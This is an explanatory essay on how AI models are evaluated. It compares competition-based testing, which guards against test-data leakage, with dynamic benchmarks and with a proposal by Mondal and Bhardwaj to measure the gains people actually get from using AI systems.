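Sculley and colleagues think the field should stop relying on fixed public benchmarks and treat competitions as its best evidence. They wrote the paper while working at Kaggle or based it on work done there. Kaggle hosts such competitions and belongs to Google, which also sells language models, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The argument still deserves attention because it is close to a defence of how the ImageNet challenge ran from 2010 to 2017.

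The ImageNet challenge took its training and test images from nearly the same source, so a good test score meant that a program would do well on more images of that kind. That guarantee is not enough for a language model, which people want to handle problems unlike those it was trained on. Testing this requires tasks that are new to the model, and no fixed public test stays new for long. In a competition, all the teams get the new tasks at the same time, so the tasks are equally new to everyone.

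Competitions have several ways to keep the answers out of the training data:

- **Nobody knows the answers yet.** In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do. Laboratories published the functions of some of them in the following months, and the organisers used those to score the predictions.
- **The organisers write new questions.** For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians wrote fresh problems.
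- **The organisers collect the test after the deadline.** The Konwinski Prize freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on software bugs that people reported in the meantime.

Kaggle can also run submitted programs on its own machines without a network connection, which keeps the test data private. The ImageNet organisers considered this arrangement but found it impractical for their test sets.

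Sculley and colleagues admit that competitions can also leak answers. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files class by class, so the timestamps revealed the answers. The artificial signals also used a less precise number format than the real ones, which left a tiny but detectable difference. They argue that thousands of competitors looking for any advantage will find such faults quickly, whereas a fault in an ordinary benchmark may go unnoticed for years. The 797 ImageNet validation images that also appear in the training set under another label are a fair example of a fault in an ordinary benchmark.

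They also answer the objection that a deadline cuts off better ideas. When they combined the entries to past contests, the result was hardly better than the winner alone, which suggests that the teams had already learned most of what could be learned from the data. This finding applies to the data and rules of a given contest, and is weaker evidence about ideas nobody had tried.

Two difficulties remain. The companies with the strongest models are unlikely to hand them over to run on someone else's machines, so a contest has to send its questions to those models over a network, and under the paper's own rule those questions cannot be reused. Sculley and colleagues suggest a common standard under which companies agree not to collect such data, but this again depends on trust. Using a new test each time also prevents a long series of comparable scores. Sculley and colleagues accept this and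 would give up reproducibility to avoid leaks. For a while the ImageNet Challenge had both reproducibility and protection from leaks, because its hidden test images were of little use to a program that had not trained on their labels.

### Tests that get harder as models improve

The word "dynamic" covers two kinds of benchmark. The first kind, such as LiveBench, replaces its questions at regular intervals. For the second kind, people look for examples that the current best model gets wrong, and researchers add those examples to the data, train a new model on it, and repeat the process. Researchers hope such a benchmark will never become too easy, because it gets harder whenever models improve.

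This second kind has a theoretical weakness. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that Hardt's group formalised the procedure and proved that progress can stall after a few rounds. The intuition is that each round adds only the latest model's mistakes. A new model can fix those but make others, including some that earlier models avoided, so the total error need not keep falling.

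The proof shows that stalling can happen, but not how often. It does not apply to benchmarks that only replace old questions with new ones, where the problems are cost and comparability.

### Measuring what people gain

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that better tests of this kind would still measure the wrong thing, because they score what a model produces, while a school or a hospital needs to know whether the people who use the model do better. They collected 28 cases in which systems with good test results disappointed in practice. In one, a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases and raised an alarm for 18% of patients. In another, about 40% of the programs that a coding assistant wrote had security flaws, although such assistants score well on tests like HumanEval.

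They propose to measure utility, defined as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal:

utility = ability after using the system − ability before

Ability here means several separate measurements, such as speed, accuracy and how much a person remembers later. Mondal and Bhardwaj want to report each one by user group, because an average can hide harm to some users.

The measured effect of an AI assistant depends on the comparison. Suppose a programmer finishes 10 tasks a week before getting an assistant and 13 with it. After six months the assistant is unavailable for a week, and the programmer finishes 9. The assistant now adds 4 tasks a week compared with the programmer working alone, but the programmer finishes 1 fewer task a week alone than before getting it. An ordinary benchmark would not measure either effect.

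The 28 cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Mondal and Bhardwaj looked for failures, so the cases cannot show how often good test results lead to good outcomes. Several, including the sepsis program, involve older prediction software and provide little evidence about generative models. The measurement Mondal and Bhardwaj ask for is also slow, because it needs real users, a comparison group and months of observation. Developers may well have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

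Sculley and colleagues discuss a related view, that only performance in real use counts and everyone should run their own tests. They agree that this is unavoidable for specialised applications, but object that the field as a whole would lose the shared, controlled comparisons that help researchers learn why one model does better than another. Mondal and Bhardwaj partly meet the objection by asking for shared data on how people use AI systems and common rules for reporting it, as medicine has for clinical trials.
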